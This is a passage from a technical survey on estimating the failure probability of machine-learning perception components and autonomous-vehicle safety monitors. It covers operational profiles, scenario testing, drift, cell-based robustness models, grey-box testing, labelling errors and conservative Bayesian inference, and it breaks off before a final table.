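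Haensel and colleagues estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a class as 1/(t + 2) after t failure-free tests, which is the posterior mean for a uniform prior. The estimated total pfd therefore depends on how finely they divide the demands into classes. After 10,000 matched failure-free tests, it is 10⁻⁴ with a single class but 8.3% with 1,000 equal classes of ten tests each, because every class starts with its own pessimistic prior. Dividing the demands this way does not change Bishop and Povyakalo's bound.

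Images are harder to count than driving situations because hardly any image occurs twice. Importance sampling needs only the ratio P(x)/Q(x), which developers can estimate by training a second model to distinguish operational images from test images. If that model is trained on equal numbers of both and correctly gives an image a probability s of being operational, the ratio is s/(1 − s). Errors in s cause errors in the weights and are hard to detect for rare images, which often matter most. Another approach divides the input space into small regions according to the network's robustness.

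Wiesbrock proposes writing the profile as an explicit model of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The model starts with an ontology, a structured description of the objects that can occur and their properties. For an automatic train, these include the type of track, its curves, the signals and the weather. Engineers give each property a probability distribution and describe dependencies with simple functions, such as one that makes summer warmer than winter. An algorithm calculates the probability of every combination, and testers draw their cases from the resulting distribution.

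The model can also supply weights for existing tests if each combination that occurs in use has some test cases. Wiesbrock warns that reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results. Reweighting also requires the failure rate within each class to be the same in the tests and in use. If the night tests took place on lit streets and the vehicle will drive on dark roads, weighting the night images by their share in use will not give the correct pfd. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each one, although he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically.

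Finer classes also reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on road images and grouped the results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people overall but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. When they combined the classes, allowing for uncertainty about each class and its share, the overall estimate stayed the same, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large by their measure.

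Such small classes are very sensitive to sorting errors. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into the foggy class, and even small amounts made the detector look better in fog. By their counts, misfiling 1% of the clear-day results would raise the apparent detection rate in fog from 23% to about 51%.

### Scenario-based testing of vehicles

Developers of autonomous vehicles increasingly test selected situations, such as another car cutting in, instead of driving until these situations arise by chance. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this practice lacks both a sound rule for when to stop testing and a way to estimate the remaining risk. Coverage measures record which situations the tests included, but they do not give a probability of failure.

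One proposed measure of reliability is the probability of failure per scenario, for a scenario drawn at random from real driving. If θᵢ is the failure probability in one type of scenario and Opᵢ is the share of real scenarios of that type, the stratified formula again gives the overall probability, Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ. Within each type, testers can concentrate on dangerous speeds and distances, then use importance sampling to correct the result.

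Zhao and colleagues also question whether selected scenarios always find faults more efficiently than ordinary driving. They consider a fault that occurs in only one type of scenario, with the tests divided equally among all types. Selected scenarios find the fault more efficiently if that type is rarer in real driving than in the tests, and less efficiently if it is more common.

Suppose a fault affects only one type of driving scenario and causes a failure in one in 10,000 real scenarios overall. If testers run 10,000 scenarios drawn from ordinary driving, they have a 37% chance of missing the fault. If they instead run 500 scenarios of each of 20 types, they have a less than 1% chance of missing it when the affected type makes up 1% of real driving, but an 82% chance when it makes up 25%.

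Most scenario tests run in simulation, which may also fail to match operational use. Zhao and colleagues suggest accepting a simulator only if its estimated failure probability is close enough to the one from road tests. In their worked example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. A first simulator gives 2.25% and fails the check, because the calculated probability that the two failure probabilities are within two percentage points of each other is 83%, below the required 95%. An improved simulator passes and then runs 50,000 scenarios.

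The large simulation adds nothing in this case. After allowing for the permitted difference of two percentage points, Zhao and colleagues obtain a 90% confidence interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate. With the same normal approximation, the 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower 90% interval of 2.1% to 4.7%. Simulation can narrow the interval only if the permitted difference is small compared with the uncertainty of the road data, and showing that the difference is that small requires more road data.

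A profile is still needed when tests count miles instead of scenarios. A million accident-free miles on quiet motorways provide little evidence about how safe a vehicle is in city centres in the rain. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) models the probability of an accident per mile as varying with road conditions, so the inference uses several related probabilities instead of one. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2026) criticises predictions that use a single probability for all miles.

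### Demands that no test covers

No weighting can correct for a class with no tests. Even a component that fails on every demand in that class would have the same test record, so the bound has to include the whole of the class's share. If untested demands make up a share u of real use and b is the bound for the rest, the overall bound is

u + (1 − u)b.

Suppose 0.5% of the images in half-night use contain fog, and none of the invented classifier's test images do. If the bound for images without fog is 7.4 × 10⁻³, the overall bound becomes 12.4 × 10⁻³. The estimated pfd does not reflect this increase, because a class without tests contributes no failures to the estimate.

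Developers can use an operational log to put an upper limit on the share of demands that fall in untested conditions. If none of 3,000 images drawn independently from the log contains fog, the share of foggy images is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. If a share of that size had to be counted as failures, a claim of 10⁻³ would have no room for failures in other conditions. The check works only for conditions that somebody recognises as missing from the tests. Developers can add tests in those conditions or, as Herd and colleagues suggest for poorly tested ones, restrict the vehicle's use.

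### Drift after deployment

A profile that was accurate at release can become outdated as seasons, routes and customers change. Developers can monitor the share of each class, image brightness, the network's confidence and faults in the data supply without knowing whether each answer was correct. But measuring the failure rate requires correct labels, which often arrive late or never. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that a bank may not learn that a borrower has defaulted until months after approving the loan.

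Small samples can miss changes that matter. If the share of night images rises from 10% to 15%, the invented classifier's estimated pfd rises by almost a third. Suppose its developers check 100 random images a week and raise an alarm if 16 or more come from night driving. They would get a false alarm in about 4% of weeks before the change and detect the change in only about 43% of weeks after it.

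An alarm also does not identify its cause. Leest and colleagues study a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a database fault replaces some activity counts with zeros, which does not affect whether customers leave. The model receives similar data in both cases.

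Leest and colleagues tested whether importance weighting could estimate the model's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, after each change. When customers really listened less, the average error was 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When the database was at fault, the error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, so importance weighting made the estimate worse. The same problem could arise if a camera's exposure control fails by day. A monitor may report more dark images, but the failure rate for genuine night images need not apply to them.

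The old bound applied only to the old profile, so the assessor needs a new one after detecting a shift. If only the class shares have changed, the assessor can measure the new shares and recalculate the bound from the existing tests. If the failure rate within a class may have changed as well, the assessor needs new labelled tests from current use. The component may have operated outside the conditions of its claim for weeks before the shift is detected.

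If a component has never failed, extra tests in the classes that have become more common can bring the bound back down, as Haensel and colleagues propose. Extra tests alone cannot restore the old bound for the invented classifier, which has failed in testing. When night images rise from 10% to 50% of its use, its 95% bound rises from 1.9 × 10⁻³ to 7.4 × 10⁻³. More testing would probably bring the bound closer to the estimated pfd of 4.2 × 10⁻³, which is still more than twice the old bound. To return to the original claim, its operators would have to limit night driving or use a better classifier.

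## Estimating a network's failure probability region by region

The methods described so far count a classifier's failures without examining the classifier. Two research groups have tried to add evidence from the inputs around each test image or from the network's internal calculations. In a third line of work, researchers still count failures but choose carefully which images people label.

### Robustness around a test image

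Testing a network on an image shows only whether it classifies that exact image correctly. It may classify a slightly noisier version differently. A network is robust around an image if small changes to the image do not alter its answer. If a small change does alter the answer, researchers call the changed image an adversarial example.

Robustness alone does not make a network reliable. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier that labels every picture "dog", which is perfectly robust but usually wrong. A reliability estimate therefore needs the share of nearby inputs that receive the correct label. Zhao and colleagues combined this share with the operational profile in a model based on small cells. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning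 Components in System Assurance*, extended the model and applied it to robots.

### The cell model step by step

The running example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. A network has to classify points in a square with sides of length 1, where each point belongs to one of two classes, such as red and green traffic lights.

Dong and colleagues first divided the square into cells. They measured the distance between two points as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. In the collected data, the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gave 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells. Two points in the same cell are therefore closer together than any pair with different labels in the data, and Dong and colleagues assumed that each cell has a single correct label.

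The second step estimates wᵢ, the probability that a demand falls in cell i, and needs no labels. Kernel density estimation replaces each data point with a smooth hump and adds up the humps. Multiplying the height of the sum at the cell's centre by the cell's area gives wᵢ. Repeating this on random resamples of the data shows how uncertain each wᵢ is.

The third step estimates pᵢ, the share of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies. If the cell contains labelled data, the model takes their label as correct. If the labels conflict, the model sets pᵢ to 1. If the cell is empty, the model runs the network on random points in it and takes the majority answer as correct. It then draws points uniformly at random from the cell and counts how many the network classifies differently from the correct label.

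The last step adds up the products:

pfd = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ, summed over all cells.

This is the stratified estimate again, with thousands of tiny classes. If the errors in all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

Σ [pᵢ² · Var(wᵢ) + wᵢ² · Var(pᵢ) + Var(wᵢ) · Var(pᵢ)].

An approximate frequentist upper bound is the estimated pfd plus 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence, or 1.96 for 97.5%.

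The table works through an invented case with only three cells.

| Cell | Operational probability (standard error) | Misclassified out of 10,000 random inputs | Contribution to the pfd | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.02) | 10 | 0.0006 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B | 0.39 (0.02) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 (0.003) | 2,000 | 0.0020 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The estimated pfd is 2.6 × 10⁻³, and the 95% bound is 3.6 × 10⁻³. Cell C receives only 1% of demands but contributes 77% of the pfd. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often demands fall in cell C, so the developers would gain more from extra usage data than from extra runs of the network.

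The formula understates the uncertainty from cell B. None of the cell's 10,000 random inputs failed, so it adds nothing to the estimate or the variance. But that result shows only that the cell's failure share is below 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, so the cell could add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to the pfd. That is minor here, but it would matter for a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴.

### Results in two dimensions

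Dong and colleagues tested the model on the Siemens data and on two other artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Failure rate on test points | Plain average over cells | Estimated pfd | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

For the Siemens data, the estimated pfd is higher than the plain average over cells. The network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the two classes, where demands are also most common.

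In all three cases, the upper bound is lower than the failure rate in testing, and for the sparse data it is almost ten times lower. Dong and colleagues explain that networks trained on such simple data are very robust, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. If the test points come from the operational profile, their failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the pfd, and a valid upper bound should rarely fall so far below it unless the test is very small.

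The vote in empty cells is a likelier explanation. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and is counted as correct, so the cell's estimated failure share is zero. The gap between the bound and the test result is widest for the sparse data, which fits this explanation.

The bounds are also implausibly close to the estimates, because the calculation treats the errors in different cells as independent. The cell probabilities must add up to 1, and neighbouring cells depend on the same data points. In the Siemens example, the humps had a width parameter of 0.2, or 50 cells. If the errors in each block of 50 × 50 cells moved together, the standard error could be up to 50 times as large. A 50-fold increase would raise the bound to about 0.0053, still far below the 0.0180 observed in testing. (The published column headed "variance" must contain standard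 errors, because the bounds follow from the formula only if it does.)

### What breaks with images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard benchmark, has 784 pixels. Dividing the brightness of each pixel into three ranges would give about 10³⁷⁴ cells, nearly all of them empty. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing only the most probable cells, until they cover 99% of use, and counting the rest as failures. This is conservative, but it adds 0.01 to the pfd, which rules out claiming a pfd below 0.01.

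Choosing a cell size is also difficult, because cells must be smaller than the distance between differently labelled images, and developers can measure that distance only in the data they have. As they collect more data, the smallest distance can only stay the same or shrink. It was 0.0044 in the sparse artificial dataset and 0.0020 in the dense one, which needed four times as many cells. The assumption of one true label fails for an image on the border between two classes, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9.

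Density estimation also needs far more data as the number of dimensions rises. Dong and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can approximately reconstruct it from them. They estimate the density of the compressed data, reconstruct some of the images and test the network under assessment on small variations of each. The reconstructions keep the main object but blur the background, so the tests could miss failures that depend on background detail.

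They have the resources to test only k regions, which they choose at random from those around the collected images. The estimate is the weighted average Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ over these k regions. This would be correct if the regions were spread evenly over the input space. But if the images are a random sample from real use, most of the regions already come from common conditions, so weighting by density appears to count the operational profile twice.

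Random selection already gives the invented classifier's night images their correct share of 10%. If day and night images occupy equal volumes of the compressed space, also weighting by density would reduce that share to 1.2% and lower the estimated pfd from 1.2 × 10⁻³ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴. A plain average over the chosen regions would avoid this error.

Failures may also be very rare within a region. If one input in a billion fails, simple random sampling needs about a billion runs to find one. Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which works toward failure through a series of conditions that are easier to meet. If about one in ten inputs that meet each condition also meets the next, nine stages of 1,000 runs each could be enough. Formal verification gives stronger evidence where it is feasible. If a proof shows that the network is correct on 80% of a region, an assessor can count the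 other 20% as failures.

### Experiments with images and robots

Zhao and colleagues applied the first version of the model to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. They tested the most probable cells in the compressed space, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the times they report per cell, this amounts to about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10.

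| Dataset | Failure rate on test images | Plain average over cells | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

The estimates are now higher than the test failure rates because both networks misclassified many slightly altered images. The estimates have no confidence bounds because Zhao and colleagues left out the variance.

How much these failures matter depends on which changes occur in real use. Dong and colleagues assume that every small change within a region is equally likely. Real cameras produce particular changes, such as different lighting, so the true failure rate near an image could be higher or lower than estimated. They accept that this assumption needs justification in each safety case.

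The estimate depends heavily on which images the network is assumed to encounter in real use. In later experiments, a second CIFAR-10 network was trained on deliberately altered images (adversarial training). It failed on 16.3% of ordinary test images, compared with 8.5% for the first network, but its estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) was lower. If the images in real use resembled the ordinary test images, the second network would fail almost twice as often as the first.

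Dong and colleagues also simulated an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its network had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. They collected the training images in a larger simulated pool so that the network would not memorise the tank. Each image contained 196,608 numbers, which the autoencoder compressed to eight. The tested regions had a radius of 0.06.

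The operational profile was fairly flat: no kind of image was much more common than the others. Weighting by the profile therefore changed the results little, and adversarial training lowered the estimated pfd. In a further experiment, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five kinds of sign. Adversarial training reduced its detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make the detector less reliable overall.

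### Classes derived from the network

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) divides the input space according to the network's behaviour. It studies obstacle detection for freight trains that run without a driver or other staff. The dangerous failure is a false negative, in which an obstacle is on the track and the network reports none. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), proposed estimating the probability that another group of undetected obstacle images remains to be found.

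A convolutional network is a chain of functions, each passing its result to the next layer. Peleska and colleagues write this chain as a single function that equals zero whenever the network gives a particular answer, such as "no obstacle". The function's derivatives show how an image can change without changing that answer. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if the network is right about both, or wrong about both in the same way, and a path of straight lines connects them along which the function stays at zero. Moving along a line gradually blends one image into another.

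An algorithm builds the first classes from the training and validation images. It compares each image with the existing classes and starts a new class if it finds no connecting line. It then does the same for every new test image. It may split one true class into several, which lengthens the test but does not change the estimated failure probability.

The method is called grey-box testing because it uses some knowledge of the network's structure. The test uses several batches of random images, each of which must include at least one image from every known class. If a batch misses a class, the testers increase the batch size and regroup the images already used. If a new class appears, they extend the test.

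Peleska and colleagues had no public collection of real railway obstacles, so they worked through the calculation with fictitious classes:

- Ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, give 55 combinations.
- Each combination has three classes of false negatives and three of false alarms, which makes 330 classes of errors.
- False negatives and false alarms each make up 2% of images, so an image has a probability of about 0.00012 of falling in any one error class.
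- On average, 52,617 random images are needed before every class has appeared. In simulations, batches of 90,000 always covered them all.

Five batches require 450,000 images. The false-negative rate averaged 0.020 over the batches, with a standard deviation of 0.00025, and the frequentist upper limit at 99.9% confidence was 0.0209. This is acceptable for the train, whose design combines several sensors and could tolerate a rate of 0.04.

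To check for unknown classes, they simulated one extra class at different probabilities. It appeared in all five batches at a probability of 10⁻⁴ but was absent from one at 10⁻⁵, so they concluded that any undiscovered class must have a probability of 10⁻⁵ or less. They give no confidence level for this figure, but one can be calculated with the failure-free formula. If none of 450,000 independent images falls outside the known classes, the combined probability of all unknown classes is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 99.9% confidence.

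### What the classes add

The coverage rule guarantees that every known class appears in the test, but not that the classes separate safe images from dangerous ones. The network answers "no obstacle" both for an empty track and for a person it fails to detect, so a path of blended images on which its answer never changes could connect the two pictures. Only labels can separate them, and the blended images have no labels. The testers therefore still have to label every test image. They also have to check why the network gave each answer, because Peleska and colleagues follow a safety standard under which a right answer for the wrong reason counts as an error. Their example is a network that identifies a hat only because there is a face underneath.

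The final estimate does not use the equivalence classes either. Adding the false negatives in all classes and dividing by the number of images gives r/n, the same estimate as ordinary counting. The batches make the upper limit less precise, because it relies on a standard deviation calculated from only five numbers. In the example, that standard deviation happened to be about half its expected value. With the expected value, the limit would be 0.0215, while the binomial formula gives 0.0206 for the same 450,000 images.

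Peleska and colleagues consider their 450,000 images a similar effort to the 367,702 needed for ordinary testing. However, they calculated the 450,000 for an error rate of 2% and the 367,702 for 4%. At 2%, ordinary testing would need about 188,000 images for the same confidence and margin of 0.001.

Peleska and colleagues prefer the grey-box test because a network may group images differently from people, which makes it hard to argue that a chosen set of obstacles is representative. This is a good reason to examine the classes when people have selected the test images, but a weaker one when the images are a random sample from real use. Such a sample includes every class in proportion to how often it occurs in use, whether or not anyone has identified it. The grey-box test also needs independent, representative images, and Peleska and colleagues expect developers to make many of these by altering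 existing ones. Altered copies of the same picture are not independent, and neither the classes nor the batches correct for this.

### Can structural evidence replace labelled tests?

| Method | Extra evidence | Human labels | Main reasons the bound may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | None | One for each test image | Dependent or unrepresentative tests, wrong labels |
| Cell model | Unlabelled usage data and the network's answers to altered inputs | Existing labels, each extended to a whole cell | Votes in empty cells, correlated errors, regions without tests |
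| Grey-box test | The network's layers and derivatives | One for each test image | The same as for operational testing |

In the cell model, one label can serve for thousands of altered images, but testing these images gives little evidence about other parts of the input space. Suppose the developers draw k regions at random from real use and find no failures in any of them. In the worst case, the network is either entirely right or entirely wrong within each region, so the k regions support the same bound as k single images. Claiming a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ with 99% confidence would still need 4,603 labelled regions. The formula that Dong and colleagues use for images would give an upper bound of zero, because it estimates the variance from differences between regions, and there are none here.

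Dong and colleagues doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning is equally rigorous with weaker assumptions. Ordinary operational testing needs fewer assumptions, but it requires many labels and cannot show how a network behaves near its test images. The cell model may be more useful for finding weak regions, or for supplying prior beliefs for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), as Zhao and colleagues had in mind. An assessor would first have to correct the model's tendency to give low estimates of failure probability in sparsely covered regions, because otherwise the prior would give too much confidence that the network has met its engineering goal.

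### Choosing which images to label

Developers can often collect operational images cheaply and pay mainly for the labels. Importance sampling lets them focus labelling on the images most likely to reveal errors. If they choose image i from N unlabelled images with probability qᵢ, each failure on it has a weight of 1/(N·qᵢ). The estimate stays unbiased as long as every image has some chance of being chosen. Dong and colleagues point out that the sampling methods in *Operation is the hardest teacher* and *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* use no evidence about robustness.

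Sampling each region separately can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the invented classifier's true pfd is 1.2 × 10⁻³, and 90% of its errors fall among the 5% of images for which it reports low confidence. The error rate is then 2.2% for those images and about 0.013% for the rest. The developers could label 1,090 low-confidence images and 1,600 others, 73% fewer than 10,000 random images, and estimate the pfd just as precisely.

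The upper bound does not improve in the same way. A typical result would be 24 errors among the low-confidence images and none among the others. The Fay–Feuer method then gives a 95% frequentist bound of 2.9 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻³ for 12 errors in 10,000 random images. A random sample of 2,690 images with three errors would give the same 2.9 × 10⁻³ bound, so selecting the images carefully has no benefit at this confidence level.

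The 1,600 other images have to represent 95% of real use, so one error among them would raise the estimated pfd by 5.9 × 10⁻⁴. The bound has to allow for such errors that the sample missed. Developers who need a safe bound therefore have to label many images on which the classifier is confident and nearly always right. Labelling 300 low-confidence images and 2,400 others would lower the bound to about 2.5 × 10⁻³ but make the estimate less precise.

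## Failure types, wrong labels and missing detail in the records

Labels determine which responses count as failures, and test records often omit the type of each failure. Wrong labels and missing detail can both make a claim too strong, even when the tests are independent and come from real use.

### Which failures the claim covers

Suppose the invented classifier detects people on the road, and 9 of its 12 errors were false alarms and 3 were missed people. A false alarm may cause needless braking, but a missed person may be run over. The 95% frequentist upper bound is 1.94 × 10⁻³ for errors of either kind and 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ for missed people. If the developers had recorded only the total, all 12 errors could have been missed people, so they could claim a bound no lower than 1.94 × 10⁻³ for missed people.

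If sudden braking could cause a collision, the claim must also cover false alarms. The assessor can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence so that the two hold together with 95% confidence. This gives bounds of 1.7 × 10⁻³ for false alarms and 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ for missed people.

The claim must also state its unit. If only 500 of the 10,000 images contained a person, the classifier missed 0.6% of the people, with a 95% upper bound of 1.5%. This is about 20 times the per-image bound, although both bounds come from the same three errors.

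Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, define the dangerous failure narrowly. In their example, a component that has to recognise stop signs causes a safety violation only if it misses a sign and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. The test therefore needs only images that contain stop signs. The component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 such images to show, with 99.99% confidence, that its miss rate is below 0.002.

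### Errors by the oracle

Littlewood and Strigini call the probability that an oracle detects what it is meant to detect its coverage, written here as s. If f is the probability that the oracle wrongly fails a correct response, the expected share of recorded failures is

sp + f(1 − p).

Solving for the pfd gives

p = (recorded failure rate − f)/(s − f).

| Oracle used for the invented classifier | Estimated pfd from 12 recorded failures in 10,000 |
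|---|---|
| No errors | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Misses 10% of failures | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Wrongly fails one correct response in 2,000 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Makes both kinds of error | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Wrongly failing correct responses has a larger effect here than wrongly passing incorrect ones, because correct responses are much more common. It also limits how low a pfd uncorrected test results can show. If an oracle wrongly fails one correct response in 1,000, even a perfect component will appear to have a pfd of 10⁻³.

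Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) point out in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that missed failures make the standard calculation optimistic. If the share of failures detected (the coverage) is known, a longer test can compensate. With 90% coverage, claiming a failure probability below 10⁻³ at 99% confidence takes 5,115 tests without a recorded failure, instead of the 4,603 needed when every failure is detected.

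Uncertainty about the coverage is a more serious problem. Ammann and colleagues show that it can limit the confidence testing can reach, unless the assessor makes very strong assumptions about the oracle. Suppose an assessor gives a component a 50% chance of having no faults and a 50% chance of being less reliable than claimed, and allows a 2% chance that the oracle cannot recognise any of this component's failures. However many tests the component passes, confidence in the claim cannot exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 98%.

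### Wrong labels on images

The formula above assumes that the oracle is equally likely to miss any failure. This assumption does not hold for human labels, because images that are hard to label are often also hard to classify. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, and found missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong object types. Most of these errors involved small objects. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) studied six companies and four research institutes and identified 18 recurring types of annotation error, including wrong class labels, ambiguous instructions and disagreement between annotators.

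Suppose 10 of the invented classifier's 10,000 labels are wrong. If the classifier was right about those 10 images, then 10 of its 12 recorded failures are labelling errors and only 2 are real. If it gave the same wrong answers as the labels, the test missed 10 failures and the real total is 22. With a label error rate of 0.1%, the real failure rate in the test could therefore be anywhere between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.2 × 10⁻³.

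Developers tend to recheck the 12 recorded failures because there are so few. This can remove false failures but cannot find hidden ones, which were recorded as successes, so it can only lower the estimated failure rate. They also need to recheck the recorded successes. If they recheck a random 1,000 of the 9,988 successes and find no hidden failures, the full set could still contain as many as 28, at 95% confidence. At a failure rate this low, even a few hidden failures matter, and ruling them out would mean rechecking most of the test.

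When a program is the oracle, engineers can plant known defects in it and see whether their checks find them. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) uses this method on programs that score AI agents. Its checks detected 56 of 63 planted defects, with six unresolved cases counted as misses.

### A safety monitor with two kinds of failure

Even when every verdict is correct, the record may leave out the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied the effect of this omission in their August 2026 paper, which also contains the three-state Markov chain described earlier. A safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle checks each manoeuvre that the main driving software proposes, and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by failing to stop an unsafe manoeuvre (a false negative).

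Let p₁ be the probability of a false positive and p₂ the probability of a false negative, both per classification. The pfd is p₁ + p₂. If the tests are independent, a particular sequence of n classifications with j false positives and k false negatives has probability

p₁ʲ · p₂ᵏ · (1 − p₁ − p₂)ⁿ⁻ʲ⁻ᵏ.

If the record shows only that r failures occurred, the assessor has to use

(p₁ + p₂)ʳ · (1 − p₁ − p₂)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

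The assessor believes with probability θ that the pfd is at most an engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is below a bound b. The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which finds the least favourable prior that fits the stated beliefs. Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, one for each combination of two kinds of record and two kinds of lower limit. The limit applies either to the total pfd alone or to p₁ and p₂ separately.

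All four give the lowest posterior confidence in the same form:

θG/[θG + (1 − θ)B].

Here G is the lowest probability of the record among pairs of values that meet the goal, and B is the highest among pairs that break the claim. After a test with no failures, the probability of the record is (1 − p₁ − p₂)ⁿ. This depends on p₁ and p₂ only through their sum, so the four theorems require the same number of classifications.

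They give different results after a single failure. The table shows the result for the earlier invented example, in which θ is 75%, ε is 10⁻⁵, b is 10⁻⁴ and the required confidence is 95%. The lower limit is 10⁻⁶ for the total, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each type. The last column shows Salako and Muhammad's much stricter vehicle example, in which a monitor fails once after 9 × 10¹¹ successes.

| Theorem | Failure types recorded | Lower limit applies to | Total demands needed, invented example | Extra classifications needed, vehicle example |
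|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Total only | 65,160 | About 9 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | No | Each type | 65,160 | About 9 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | Yes | Total only | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 4 | Yes | Each type | About 79,300 | About 10¹³ |

Theorem 3 gives zero confidence because its assumptions allow a component that meets the goal to have no false positives. The worst prior puts all of θ on such a component, so one false positive rules that component out. A false negative has the same effect, because the worst prior can instead put all of θ on a component that has no false negatives.

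In the vehicle example, the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is no worse than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and neither type of failure can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. The first 9 × 10¹¹ successes support a claim of about 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁰, only slightly weaker than the goal. If the failure types are unknown, the worst prior places θ at the goal. One failure is almost equally likely at the goal and at the bound, so confidence falls only slightly and recovers fairly soon.

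If the failure was a false positive, the worst-case prior can include a component at the goal that fails almost entirely through false negatives, with a false positive probability of only 10⁻¹⁵, and a component at the bound that fails almost entirely through false positives. The observed failure is then about 110,000 times more probable for the component at the bound. Further successes have to outweigh that factor, but they barely distinguish the two components because their total pfds differ by less than 1%. Theorem 4 therefore needs about 10¹³ extra classifications, three orders of magnitude more than when the failure types are ignored.

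### Why pooling failures can be optimistic

CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only for a given record and statistical model. Adding the failure types changes the record, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though counting every error as a failure and using the worst prior both seem cautious.

For any one prior, confidence based on the pooled record is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible combination of failure types, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

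If two failures of unknown type occur in the invented example, the pooled calculation requires about 111,700 demands. With separate lower limits, one failure of each type also requires about 111,700, but two of the same type require about 138,100. An assessor who cannot find out the types should use 138,100.

The pooled result is still a correct worst case for a record without failure types. The lower confidence figure is based on a stricter standard, that the claim would still hold if someone later recovered the types. This standard is sensible when the original sensor data still exist and an investigator could examine them.

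The remedy is useful only if the assessor can justify a lower limit on the probability of each failure type. Otherwise, Theorem 3 applies and any failure reduces the result to zero. Salako and Muhammad suggest deriving the limit from evidence about how often each kind of situation occurs and the best the monitor could do in it. For example, if at least one manoeuvre in 10,000 is unsafe and no comparable monitor could miss fewer than one in 1,000 of these, the probability of a false negative is at least 10⁻⁷ per classification.

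### Leaving out the operating conditions

A pooled record can also leave out where the failures and successes occurred. Popov compares three ways to assess a vehicle fleet after 500 miles in five operating conditions. The first uses a single accident probability for all miles, and the second applies CBI to that probability. The third, which Popov calls a white-box model, gives each condition its own accident probability and its own share of future driving, and updates both.

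The numbers in this example are invented. Before the test, the most dangerous condition was expected to make up 10% of driving, but it accounted for 127 of the 500 test miles, so its expected share in the white-box model rises to 23%. Even if the test has no accidents, the expected accident probability for the whole fleet rises from 2.29 × 10⁻³ to 2.45 × 10⁻³ per mile, although the expected probability within each condition falls. If the expected shares had stayed the same, the fleet-wide probability would have fallen to 1.95 × 10⁻³.

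The table shows confidence that the accident probability is below 0.002 per mile. This confidence was 41.2% before the test. The recalculated figures use Popov's priors, and the figures after two accidents are approximate for the first and third models.

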